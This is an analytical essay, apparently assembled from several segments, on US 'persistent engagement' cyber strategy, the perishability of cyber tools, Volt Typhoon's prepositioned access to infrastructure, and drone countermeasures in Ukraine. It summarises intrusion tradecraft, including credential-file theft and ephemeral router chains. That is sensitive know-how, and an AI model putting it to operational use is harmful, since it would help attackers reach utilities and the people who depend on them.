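No ransomware attack spoiled the 2020 vote count, but again it is unclear whether anyone had planned one. Wired later published leaked messages from late October 2020 in which a member of the criminal group proposed attacking American hospitals and mentioned 428 of them. Several hospitals did suffer ransomware attacks that autumn. The group could evidently still do serious harm after the operation, and it is unclear from the messages whether its members wanted revenge or money.

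Both operations fit the argument that an expiring capability is most useful when its owner needs it only briefly. In *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, Ferren strongly criticises relying on offence yet accepts that cyber operations can protect events with a fixed date, such as elections. But neither operation shows that continuous pressure gradually wears an opponent down, which is the larger claim of persistent engagement.

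### Hunting on other countries' networks

In a "hunt forward" mission, a foreign government invites a Cyber Command team to search its networks for intruders. The team works beside local staff, looks for malware and unusual activity, and shares what it finds with the host. Defenders can then use the findings to look for the intruders' methods on American networks. These missions are also a frequent source of the malware that Cyber Command publishes.

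According to Rudd, its teams have gone on more than a hundred of these missions to over 30 countries, including more than two dozen missions in 2025. He wrote that the work constrains what adversaries can do and makes internet users safer. Both effects are plausible, but his figures cover only the number of missions, not how many intruders lost access or for how long.

The best evidence of results comes from Ukraine. American specialists, some of them from Cyber Command, searched Ukrainian networks in the months before Russia's invasion of February 2022. The Financial Times reported that they found and removed a program that could have wiped the railway's computers. Nearly a million people escaped by train in the first ten days of the war. A similar program went unnoticed at the border police and disabled computers at a crossing into Romania while crowds were trying to leave.

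This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the public record, but it is only one pair of cases, and the attackers may never have intended to trigger the railway malware. It also shows why hunt forward is easier to justify than disruption. Removing the malware protected the host's machines from it, even if the operation neither discouraged Russia nor wore it down. Sutton likewise credits better defences, supported by the United States and private companies, with limiting some of Russia's most destructive attacks on Ukraine.

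### Do adversaries achieve less?

In 2019, soon after the policy began, Jason Healey, a cyber-conflict scholar at Columbia University, asked in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* whether American operations would produce negative feedback, in which rivals respond to pressure by doing less, or positive feedback, in which each side's operations provoke more from the other. Healey and Neil Jenkins then proposed in *Rough-and-Ready* (2019) that analysts test this by tracking whether attacks on the United States became more or less frequent and severe after the policy changed. They accepted that this could not prove what caused a change. But supporters expected a large improvement, which should be visible, so its absence would be evidence against their view.

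An early disappointment came in 2020, when Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the tainted updates, and the spies broke into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The intrusion went undetected for most of the year, while Cyber Command was busy defending the election, until FireEye, a private security company, discovered it in December. "Defend forward" was meant to catch campaigns like this before they reached American networks, though supporters can say that no strategy stops every intrusion.

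North Korea is a fairer test because the theorists used its thefts as an example of cyber operations that add up to a strategic gain. They cited an estimate of $2 billion for 2016 to 2019, or about half a billion a year. Sutton quotes figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, of more than $2 billion in 2025 and over $6 billion in total. By these estimates, North Korea stole roughly four times as much in 2025 as in an average year from 2016 to 2019. The two estimates use different methods, and the cryptocurrency market also grew enormously, which left more to steal. Even so, the total should have been lower if persistent engagement had been denying North Korea its gains.

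China is the most important case. Its hackers have broken into telephone companies, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, and into infrastructure they could sabotage in a war. Sutton told Congress that these groups persisted even after discovery and described China's intent as "undeterred", even while arguing for more of the same kind of pressure.

Ferren explains why pressure that works on a small group may fail against China. To disrupt a hacking group's servers, Cyber Command has to get into them and stay there long enough to prepare an operation. China has invested heavily in keeping outsiders out, and when an operation succeeds, the hacking work can move to one of many other contractors. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs six months to get into a group's servers and the group needs two weeks to replace them. If the team has to start again each time, the group is offline for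 two weeks in every six and a half months, or about 8 percent of the time. A gang that needs six months to rebuild would be offline half the time.

Ferren helped write the Biden administration's national cybersecurity strategy and has views on its replacement, but he credits persistent engagement with successes against the Islamic State's propaganda, Russian election interference and ransomware groups. The first is doubtful evidence for the doctrine because Cyber Command began its main operation against the propaganda network in 2016, before the policy changed. The ransomware successes were often temporary. For example, a multinational operation that included Cyber Command drove the gang REvil offline in October 2021, but Chainalysis recorded a new high of about $1.1 billion in ransom payments in 2023.

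These outcomes are discouraging, but no one can tell from them what would have happened without persistent engagement. China's cyber forces were growing anyway, and North Korea might have stolen even more. When an operation stops an attack before it begins, outsiders have nothing to count, and governments keep their best examples secret.

The number of detected attacks can also be misleading, because persistent engagement is partly a way of detecting them. Suppose a rival runs 100 campaigns a year and defenders detect half. American operations then cut the number of campaigns to 80, while hunt forward missions raise the detection rate to 75 percent. The defenders now count 60 campaigns instead of 50, so hostile activity appears to have risen even though it fell by a fifth.

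Very serious attacks are harder to miss, but there are too few of them for a modest improvement to show. If they used to happen four times a year and persistent engagement reduced that to three, the expected totals for eight years before and eight years after would be 32 and 24. If attacks are independent, a difference that large would appear about one time in three even if the policy had no effect. On the public evidence, Healey and Jenkins's test therefore rules out a dramatic success but not a small one.

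Even the side that carries out an operation may struggle to establish what it achieved. President Trump said a cyberattack caused the power cuts in Venezuela during the American operation to seize President Nicolás Maduro. But experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could plausibly explain the power cuts.

The adversary's internal records, if they became available, could settle many of these questions by showing which campaigns it cancelled, how much time it spent rebuilding and whether its managers blamed the Americans. The leaked TrickBot messages suggest what such evidence might look like, but leaks from criminal groups are much more common than leaks from the Chinese army.

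### Does continuous contact escalate?

The evidence on escalation is better, partly because a war would be hard to hide. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals had any, and most incidents were mild. The Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used a later version of the dataset, with 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, and found little sign of attacks provoking further attacks.

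Those data cover the period before persistent engagement. They show that states usually tolerated being hacked, but not that states would tolerate constant hacking under a declared policy. A newer version has 429 incidents and runs to 2020, but the researchers also widened their search, so we can't tell from the higher total whether activity increased after 2018. All versions rely on incidents that became public, so they leave out unreported retaliation.

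Experiments help explain the restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), asked Americans how their country should respond to an attack. They varied the means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) but kept the damage comparable. Respondents were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, which suggests that they cared about the method as well as the harm.

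That restraint may not hold if a cyberattack kills people. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. Persistent engagement normally stays well below that level, but a misjudged operation against a hospital or a power grid might cause deaths.

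Wargames put people closer to a government's position in a crisis. Schneider reviewed six games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016, in which officials and military experts managed an escalating conflict. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after they had started using conventional weapons, partly because they worried about escalation. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran a game with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams had a cyber exploit against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system might be vulnerable. Confidence in an exploit was more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable, because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, while fear did not push players into using nuclear weapons early.

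This result is relevant to perishability because a government that regularly breaks into its rivals' networks may become more confident that its tools work, and the game suggests that misplaced confidence is riskier than doubt.

Erica Lonergan (who published earlier work under the name Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan offer the fullest explanation of why cyber operations seldom escalate. Their *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) argues that a state that wants to retaliate in cyberspace may not have a suitable capability ready, since gaining access to a particular target takes time. Even if it has one, the effects are uncertain and usually limited. Leaders may also hesitate to give up a tool or a source of intelligence. And a cyberattack rarely does enough damage to justify a response with bombs. Perishability is thus part of the reason cyber operations seldom escalate,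 because a state whose tools have expired cannot immediately retaliate with them.

The American clash with Iran in June 2019 fits this account. After Iran shot down an American drone, Trump cancelled an air strike at the last moment, and Cyber Command attacked a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The New York Times reported in late August that Iran was still trying to recover the data. Iran did not openly retaliate with military force for the cyberattack, but the operation did not make it noticeably more cautious either. In September, a drone and missile attack that Washington blamed on Iran briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil output.

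If cyber operations rarely provoke rivals because they do little harm, they are unlikely to hurt those rivals enough to change their behaviour. Supporters of persistent engagement would then have to justify it by its other effects, such as better intelligence and faster repair. The record of mild operations is also poor evidence that a much more harmful one would not provoke a rival.

Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis also warned, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), against assuming that cyber operations will have the same effects in a crisis as they have had in the past. Nearly all the evidence comes from calm periods, when a cyber operation can reduce tension because it gives leaders a way to respond without killing anyone. When both sides expect war, the same intrusion may look like the start of an attack, and each side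 has more reason to act first.

### Operations on allies' servers

Adversaries often rent computers in countries friendly to the United States, so disrupting an attack "at its source" can mean deleting data in Germany or Sweden. Before the 2016 operation against the Islamic State's propaganda, American officials argued over whether to warn the countries where the servers stood. Some feared a warning would leak, while others thought acting without one would damage intelligence and police cooperation with those countries. If the Russian account is correct, the operation against the Internet Research Agency also reached servers in two European countries, one of them a NATO ally.

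Smeets pointed out in 2020 that operations on allied networks could do more than offend allies. If Cyber Command wipes a server that an allied intelligence service is secretly monitoring, that service loses its view of the adversary. Rivals could also route their operations through allied networks to provoke disputes between the United States and its allies. Smeets recommended that the United States and its allies agree in advance on when one may act on another's networks.

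Allies also disagree about the law. France declared in 2019 that another state's cyber operation violates its sovereignty if it penetrates French systems or has effects on French territory. Hunt forward missions avoid this problem because the host country requests them. The problem may get worse as more people take part in disruption. Defense One reported that the administration moved in August 2026 to let vetted American companies carry out approved operations against foreign criminals, and that it remained unclear how government departments would avoid interfering with one another's work.

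### More requests than teams

Continuous contact also takes a lot of people. According to Otto, Sutton said at the September conference that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". Rudd told the Senate that his teams met readiness standards but were too few for the threat. He said the Pentagon had not fully foreseen the need for sustained, large-scale operations when it approved the force in 2012. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Cyber Command's structure and forces had hardly changed since its creation 15 years earlier.

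The Pentagon's answer is Cyber Command 2.0, a reform it approved in autumn 2025. The reform is meant to keep specialists in the force for longer, and includes new organisations for recruitment, advanced training and testing technology. It has had early problems. According to DefenseScoop headlines from autumn 2026, a new incentive scheme could have cut some cyber troops' pay, but the Pentagon authorised a one-year transition to prevent this. Sutton and Rudd also expect AI to take over some of the work, and the Army's cyber command has mapped out a whole defensive team of AI agents.

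Commanders also want cyber support for conventional wars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* doubted that Cyber Command could support a war while speeding up its separate disruption campaigns. Van de Velde raised the same trade-off in 2023, and Ferren argues that the campaigns have already diverted attention from planning, exercises and tools designed for military targets.

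## Can an expiring capability be held in reserve, and what part of it lasts?

A cyber tool built for a war is useful only if it still works when the war begins. Theorists of persistent engagement doubt that planners can count on a tool lasting that long, and advise them to seize opportunities as they arise. Yet China, Russia and the United States have all reportedly prepared ways into an opponent's systems well before a conflict.

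### Access prepared in advance

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials say works for the Chinese government, which denies any involvement. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021 and places its victims on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with important US bases. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries exposed the group in May 2023.

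The following February, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a fuller account with other American and allied agencies, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They had found signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The victims provided communications, energy, transport and water. The American agencies were highly confident that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, partly because it did little inside the networks beyond studying them and stealing passwords.

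The group usually gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall. It then looks for an administrator's password and uses it to reach the server that controls logins for the whole organisation. From that server it copies a file containing scrambled versions of everyone's passwords, which it can try to unscramble on its own computers. If this works, it can log in like an employee. It also relies on administration tools already on the network, so it leaves little malware for defenders to find.

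Patching the firewall no longer keeps such an intruder out. But people change their passwords, so the group comes back to steal the new ones. In one organisation it probably copied the password file from three servers over four years, and in another it did so twice in nine months. The access can therefore outlast the exploit that first provided it, as long as the intruder keeps its stolen passwords up to date.

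Officials and researchers disagree about how much of this access survived exposure. The Record's *NSA* reported that Kristina Walter of the NSA said in July 2025 that the hackers had "really failed" to stay quietly inside American networks. An FBI official added that the publicity had forced them to abandon earlier methods. But in February 2026, The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reported that Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said the group was still breaking into utilities and that nobody would ever find some of the sites it had compromised. Sutton's testimony two months later, that such groups persist after discovery, fits Lee's account better than Walter's.

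Both accounts could be true, because defenders can evict an intruder only after they find it. One American utility, which Volt Typhoon had occupied for about 300 days, changed the layout of its network to remove any access the group still had, according to ITPro's *300 days under the radar*. Lee thought that several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove such intruders, but that many water utilities never would. (Dragos sells help of this kind, and the NSA was describing its own success, so neither is a neutral judge.)

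Access held in reserve may also be useful before a conflict begins. Michael Horka, a researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that the hackers had taken documents about military operations and the structure of networks. He thought they were both spying and preparing for a conflict, whereas the American agencies had judged in 2024 that their behaviour did not look like traditional espionage. If Horka is right, the intelligence partly makes up for the effort of keeping the access, and victims will find it hard to tell routine spying from preparation for an attack.

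The United States reportedly built a similar reserve against Iran. In February 2016 the New York Times described Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and a war began. At its height it involved thousands of American military and intelligence personnel, who spent tens of millions of dollars and placed implants in Iranian networks. The government shelved the plan after the nuclear agreement of July 2015. American planners evidently thought such a reserve was worth its cost, but nobody knows how much of it would have worked.

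About an hour before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia used prepared access to attack a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The network had customers in the Ukrainian armed forces. Viasat said the intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the network's management system. They then sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of modems, which could no longer connect. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

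The attack worked when it was most useful, but its military value is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called it a huge loss of communications. He later said the army had used the satellite link mainly as a backup to landlines. Viasat also sent nearly 30,000 replacement modems, and terminals for Starlink, a rival satellite service, began to reach Ukraine within days.

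The most recent case is the American raid of 3 January 2026 that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Defense One (2026) reported that the operation included cyberattacks on radar, the internet and the power grid in Caracas. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, citing the New York Times, reported that the hackers restored the city's electricity within minutes, but that neighbourhoods near the base where the Americans seized Maduro had none for up to three days. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* described significant physical damage to at least three substations, which may explain the longer outages.

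Cyber operations were probably not decisive in the raid. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* pointed out that the mission depended on disabling Venezuela's air defences, which jamming or bombs could also have done. The country's power grid had been failing for years, and its air defences may have been in poor condition too, so the raid is weak evidence about what prepared access could do to an opponent with well-maintained systems. The raid does suggest how long such access takes to prepare. A retired American admiral, quoted by Brumfield, thought that for this one-night campaign, finding the cyber targets had probably taken months and working on the conventional ones had taken days.

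States can therefore hold cyber capabilities back, in China's case for years, but they cannot be sure how many will still work when a war starts. Suppose a state has footholds in ten utilities, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of still working at that point. All ten will work less than 3 percent of the time, but at least five will work about 95 percent of the time. A plan for widespread disruption can tolerate such losses, but a plan that depends on attacking a single radar needs a backup. The 95 percent figure assumes that defenders who find one foothold learn nothing about the others, but the searches after the 2024 advisory show that they often learn something.

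### Why a hidden reserve deters poorly

A reserve that would be useful in a war may do little to prevent one. Schelling explained that a threat works only if the victim knows what will happen to it. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that a state often cannot reveal a cyber capability without losing it. If a state reveals that it has broken into an enemy's command network, the enemy will look for the intruder and close the way in.

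If a government tries to deter a rival by threatening to black out its capital but offers no proof, the rival may think it is bluffing. If it names the substations it can reach, the rival's engineers will know where to search. It could cut the power for a minute, but that would only prove that the capability worked before the engineers started searching.

Gartzke and Lindsay were most worried about secret access to nuclear command systems. A state that believes it can stop its enemy's missiles from launching may take more risks in a crisis. The enemy, unaware that its deterrent is compromised, sees no reason to back down. Both sides then overestimate their positions, so the secrecy that preserves the capability also makes war more likely.

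The difficulty is smaller when the victim cannot act quickly on what it learns. Ralph Langner, a security consultant known for analysing Stuxnet, estimated in *Cyber Power* that making safety systems in chemical and nuclear plants highly resilient often takes five to ten years. A threat against such a plant could therefore remain believable for some time after the attacker revealed it, unlike a threat that depends on a stolen password, which the victim can change immediately.

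Even a rival that believes the attacker has access may doubt what the attacker can do with it. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Lennart Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that cyber operations trade speed, intensity and control against one another. The attacker works inside systems that somebody else designed and runs, so it needs time to learn how they behave while avoiding discovery. If it hurries, it is more likely to make mistakes or be noticed. A more damaging effect usually requires deeper access or more machines, which takes longer and makes the consequences harder to predict.

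Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 200,000 households for several hours, by Langner's figures. A more elaborate attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for only about an hour. NotPetya did far more damage in 2017, but it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. The later cases look similar. The Viasat attack was well timed but also reached German wind farms. In Caracas, the Americans apparently could control the lights precisely but needed months of preparation for a brief effect.

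This trade-off matters for deterrence because a good threat needs a punishment that is severe enough to frighten the rival, ready when the provocation comes, and controllable enough that the state making the threat would dare to carry it out. Preparing access in advance makes the eventual attack faster, but the target may discover that access during the long wait beforehand. Langner thought that an attacker could launch a sophisticated strike within days only if it had already infiltrated the target or the target was among the worst defended.

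### Can a reputation for skill deter?

A state might avoid the secrecy problem by being known for its general skill without revealing any particular tool. Langner argued that a rational cyber power would infiltrate its rivals' infrastructure on a large scale without attacking it. He thought such a power need not worry much about being caught, because each intrusion that becomes public adds to its reputation. His example was a group of Iranian hackers who broke into the controls of a small floodgate in New York State. The United States indicted them, but leading American publications also speculated about Iran's ability to cripple American infrastructure. Langner thought Iran must have considered that publicity worth the indictments.

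American statements about Venezuela followed a similar pattern. President Trump credited the blackout to "a certain expertise we have", and U.S. Cyber Command later wrote that it was proud of how its personnel had integrated cyber effects and intelligence into the mission. Both advertised skill without revealing methods, though RUSI cautioned that once operations are public, adversaries learn from them and access becomes harder to keep.

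China may have used its reputation more directly. The Wall Street Journal, in a report excerpted by the blog Law in Action, cited people familiar with a secret meeting in December 2024 who said Chinese officials had acknowledged Beijing's role in the attacks on American infrastructure. The Journal reported that the Americans took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. If they were right, China was able to make use of operations that were already partly exposed.

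A rival can infer from a state's reputation that the state could hurt it, but not how or for how long. That may make a government more cautious about starting a war, but it is a poor way to back a specific demand. A reputation can also fade. Many observers expected Russian cyber operations to do much more in 2022 than they did, and Russia's threats became less frightening as a result.

Publicity also encourages the rival to improve its defences. After the 2024 advisory, owners of American infrastructure contacted the NSA to report signs of Volt Typhoon and ask for help. No crisis has yet tested whether the campaign has made Washington less willing to defend Taiwan. Officials who worry about Volt Typhoon have mostly tried to remove it, which is a normal response to a weapon that the target can disarm.

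### Tools and the capacity to make them

A reputation for skill outlasts a burned exploit because the people who built the exploit can build another. In his book *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets divided a military cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. These parts wear out in different ways:

| Part of a cyber force | What it includes | How a state can lose it |
|---|---|---|
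| People | Hackers, but also engineers, testers, linguists and lawyers | They leave, or their skills go out of date |
| Exploits | Code that takes advantage of particular flaws | The target installs a patch |
| Tools | Programs for moving through a network, spying or causing damage | Defenders learn to recognise them |
| Infrastructure | Servers and relays for operations, and copies of targets for practice | Investigators trace or seize the servers, or the target changes |
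| Organisation | Legal authority, division of work, links with spy agencies | Governments reorganise or manage it badly |

Smeets considered people the most important part of a cyber capability. An experienced team keeps its skills even if a patch removes its exploit overnight. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he explained how much of Stuxnet depended on knowledge other than hacking. The United States and Israel mapped the plant at Natanz and rebuilt part of it with centrifuges from Libya so that they could test the code repeatedly. This work required nuclear scientists. Sandworm, the Russian military unit behind the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, likewise improved over several years as it learned how the grid worked.

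Such skills also fade if nobody uses them. Smeets noted that some European countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, set up cyber commands that need a parliamentary mandate to operate and cannot operate in peacetime. He asked how they could then recruit, train and keep good people. This partly supports the view that continuous operations keep a force ready. But a state can also train its people without attacking anyone, by defending its own networks, practising on replicas or sending teams on hunt forward missions.

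In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that whether attack is easier than defence depends on how skilfully each side's organisations manage complicated systems and how much each side values the outcome, not on technology alone. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, although both probably thought the stakes far exceeded the costs. Copying a finished exploit is almost free, so the main expense is the skilled work that produces it.

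Volt Typhoon's recent methods show how a capable organisation can treat its equipment as disposable. The group used to hide the origin of its traffic by routing it through the KV-botnet, a network of hijacked routers that American authorities disrupted in operations announced in early 2024. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) reports that the hackers had already begun building a replacement, which Lumen first saw operating consistently in November 2023, shortly before the first takedown.

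The replacement consists of chains of hijacked devices, such as home routers and internet-connected gadgets. The group uses each chain for a single break-in and then abandons it. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group can assemble a new chain in less than two minutes and that its sessions last about four hours on average. It reserves particular types of device for particular positions in the chain. Dragos described a separate group that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. Horka told Kapko that defenders can remove individual pieces, but that taking away the group's ability to rebuild them is much harder.

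These relays are as perishable as anything in cyberspace, but losing them hardly weakens the group. Over three years, Lumen's researchers did notify hundreds of victims and help uncover at least four zero-days that the group had used, but defenders can expose one exploit after another and still face the same organisation.

A state that uses a cyber capability cannot recover everything it loses by building a new one. The Iranians at first blamed Stuxnet's damage on accidents and dismissed some of their own staff. Smeets pointed out that if centrifuges start to fail again, the Iranians will immediately suspect a cyberattack. A skilled team can find new flaws in the plant's software, but Iran's engineers will still know that such attacks are possible.

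### A stock that needs constant refilling

A simple illustration shows how expiry affects a contest between two states. Let *d* be the fraction of a state's tools that expire each year, and *p* the number of new tools it makes:

stock(next year) = (1 − *d*) × stock + *p*

The stock stops changing when the new tools exactly replace the expired ones, which happens at *p*/*d*. Suppose that a quarter of all tools expire each year. A state that makes 20 a year settles at 20/0.25 = 80 tools, and one that makes 10 a year settles at 40. If the larger producer then stops, its lead disappears in the third year:

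| Years since the larger producer stopped | Its stock | Stock of the state still making 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 34 | 40 |
| 4 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 19 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but the relationship between output and expiry is general. If both states lose tools at the same rate, the one that makes twice as many ends up with twice the stock, whether that rate is 5 percent or 50 percent a year. The rate determines how long existing tools remain useful after production stops. If the larger producer stopped while the other continued, it would lose its lead after one year if half the tools expired annually, but only after nearly five years at 13.5 percent, the annual loss implied by the mean exploit life that Ablon and Bogart measured.

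The capacity to make tools also decays, but usually more slowly. Suppose the larger producer keeps working but stops hiring, and its output falls by a tenth each year as specialists leave. After three years it would still have about 71 tools, compared with 34 if it had stopped production. The more lasting part of a government's cyber advantage is therefore its workforce and the institutions that train it, which are harder for outsiders to count than exploits and take longer to build.

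The equation counts all tools equally, although one excellent tool may be worth more than fifty poor ones. A larger stock also does not necessarily give a state more power over its rival. If both states have enough access to do what they want, the difference between 80 tools and 40 may not matter.

### Perishable does not mean insufficient

Expiry and insufficiency are separate problems. A nuclear power has to keep replenishing the tritium in its warheads, but it can decide that 200 warheads are enough and pay for the upkeep indefinitely.

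A cyber force could in principle work the same way. Suppose a state believes that being able to disable ten utilities at once would deter a rival, and each tool has a 50 percent chance of working. By the calculation Brodie used for bombs, it needs about 10/0.5 = 20 tools. If a quarter of them expire each year, it has to make five replacements a year. Although the tools are highly perishable, keeping 20 is enough, however many the rival has.

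Now suppose that tools never expire, but the rival keeps adding backup systems, so the number of utilities the state must disable doubles every two years, from 10 to 20 and then to 40. The state needs 20 tools at first, 40 after two years and 80 after four. Any fixed stock eventually becomes too small, even though each tool still works as well as before on the system it was made for.

In cyberspace the two problems often have the same cause, which is why people confuse them. When a target patches a flaw, the attacker's exploit stops working and other attacks that relied on the flaw become harder. But the two problems need different remedies. A state can deal with expiry by producing replacements at a steady rate, but if the target keeps improving, the state has to improve at least as quickly to keep its advantage.

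This made Langner optimistic about defence. He argued that no bunker can withstand a nuclear blast, but a cyber weapon is only as effective as its target's vulnerabilities allow. Technologically advanced countries could therefore outspend their rivals on protection until attacks became too costly. Effective missile defences would create the same problem for a nuclear power.

How much is enough also depends on what the state wants to achieve. No known cyberattack has done anywhere near as much damage as a nuclear strike, and Langner thought it would be very difficult to kill as many people with code as died on 11 September 2001. But China may want much less than that from Volt Typhoon. Sutton told Congress that such access could let China disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. If a delay of a few days would help China in a war over Taiwan, a moderate number of working footholds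 in ports, railways and waterworks might be enough. Better protection for that infrastructure would change the number needed far more than the size of the American cyber arsenal would.

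## How fast do AI-enabled weapons lose their edge in battle?

Cyber tools usually expire out of sight, but soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have seen new weapons lose much of their effect within weeks. AI has played a smaller part in this than its reputation suggests. Jamming caused the fastest well-documented loss, and most of the AI at the front consists of small programs that steer a drone over the last few hundred metres or pick out vehicles in video.

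### Jammers, image tracking and cables

The contest over drones began in spring 2022, when Ukrainian troops used Chinese-made camera drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), these drones depended on radio to receive commands and send back video. Russia deployed truck-mounted jammers, which drown out such signals with noise on the same frequencies. Ukrainian crews added amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, and by autumn their drones could fly 10.5 kilometres.

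First-person-view (FPV) drones appeared in early 2023. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and flies it and its explosives into the target. That year, jammers shrank from multi-tonne trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, and radio listeners worked out which frequencies the drones used so that jammers could concentrate on those frequencies. Jamming or terrain often cut the pilot's link to the drone in the last few hundred metres of an attack.

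Onboard image tracking lets a drone finish the attack without that link. The pilot selects a target while the radio still works, and the drone's computer stores the patch of pixels that shows it. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) explains that the software then scores patches in later frames by how likely they are to show the same object, and steers the drone towards the best match. More expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, but cheap chips brought it to disposable drones. Basic versions follow contrast in the image, while more advanced ones use machine learning to recognise types of vehicle.

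Russia first used image tracking in the second half of 2023, on the Lancet-3 attack drone, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. Grossman and Goldman write that the technology let Ukraine's drones defeat Russian jamming, but few drones had it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reported that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to 0.5 percent of the about 2 million drones the country built that year. ISW found that neither side was using AI drones at scale by June 2025.

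Fibre-optic drones, a much simpler answer to jamming, spread faster. Commands and video travel through a thin cable that the drone unreels behind it, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam or detect. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, but armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades and the design is easy to manufacture.

Ukraine had experimented with fibre-optic drones since 2022 but struggled to produce them in large numbers. According to ISW, Russian ones began to cause serious trouble in mid-2024. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* reports that their use surged that autumn, especially in Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukraine had invaded. Russia expanded production from November. Grossman and Goldman date the resulting Russian advantage to 2025.

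Fibre-optic guidance and image tracking are both ways around the same jammers, so the first did not defeat the second. Russia gained from fibre-optic guidance because Ukrainian troops relied heavily on jamming for protection, and because the cable worked well sooner than machine vision did.

Ukraine then copied the idea. By mid-2025 its output was rising sharply, and within months the authorities had approved more than 80 Ukrainian fibre-optic designs, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. One unit had a model that could reach about 40 kilometres. Yet in January 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said his forces were still only "catching up" in this type of drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported his remark and also described shortages and deliveries of defective drones. In The Moscow Times' *A Revolution in Drone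 Warfare* (2026), a Ukrainian drone maker said the difficulty was expanding production and that Ukraine could catch up within a few months.

### Interceptors and swarms

Since jammers cannot stop a drone controlled through a cable, both armies have returned to physical defences. Kostiuk and colleagues describe improvised armour, small-arms fire and interceptor drones. These methods work however the attacking drone is guided, so they also threaten drones with image tracking.

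Fibre-optic drones remained useful to Russia in a larger campaign against Ukrainian supply routes that also used glide bombs and long-range drones. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that this campaign had probably enabled Russian advances near Pokrovsk and later Hulyaipole, and that Russia was continuing it to prepare for an offensive in spring and summer 2026. Because Russia used so many weapons together, nobody can say how much fibre-optic drones contributed to its advances.

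Developers on both sides are also working on swarms, groups of drones that divide targets and coordinate their routes. In May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day in test groups of two to six. ISW reported that these drones could select targets and attack without an operator's approval. Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer usually fly three to eight drones together. In February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues still considered swarming experimental, partly because the drones need reliable communications.

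Kunertova (2026) notes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that jamming works against autonomous drones only if they communicate with one another. A lone drone with image tracking can complete its final approach despite jamming, but a more advanced swarm may be vulnerable again because its drones need to communicate.

### Hit rates and who reports them

According to the best-known estimate of what AI adds, from CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a mission needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent with each other, since an attacker needs nearly seven drones on average for each success at a 15 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent. On cost alone, the better drone would be worth buying at up to five times the price.

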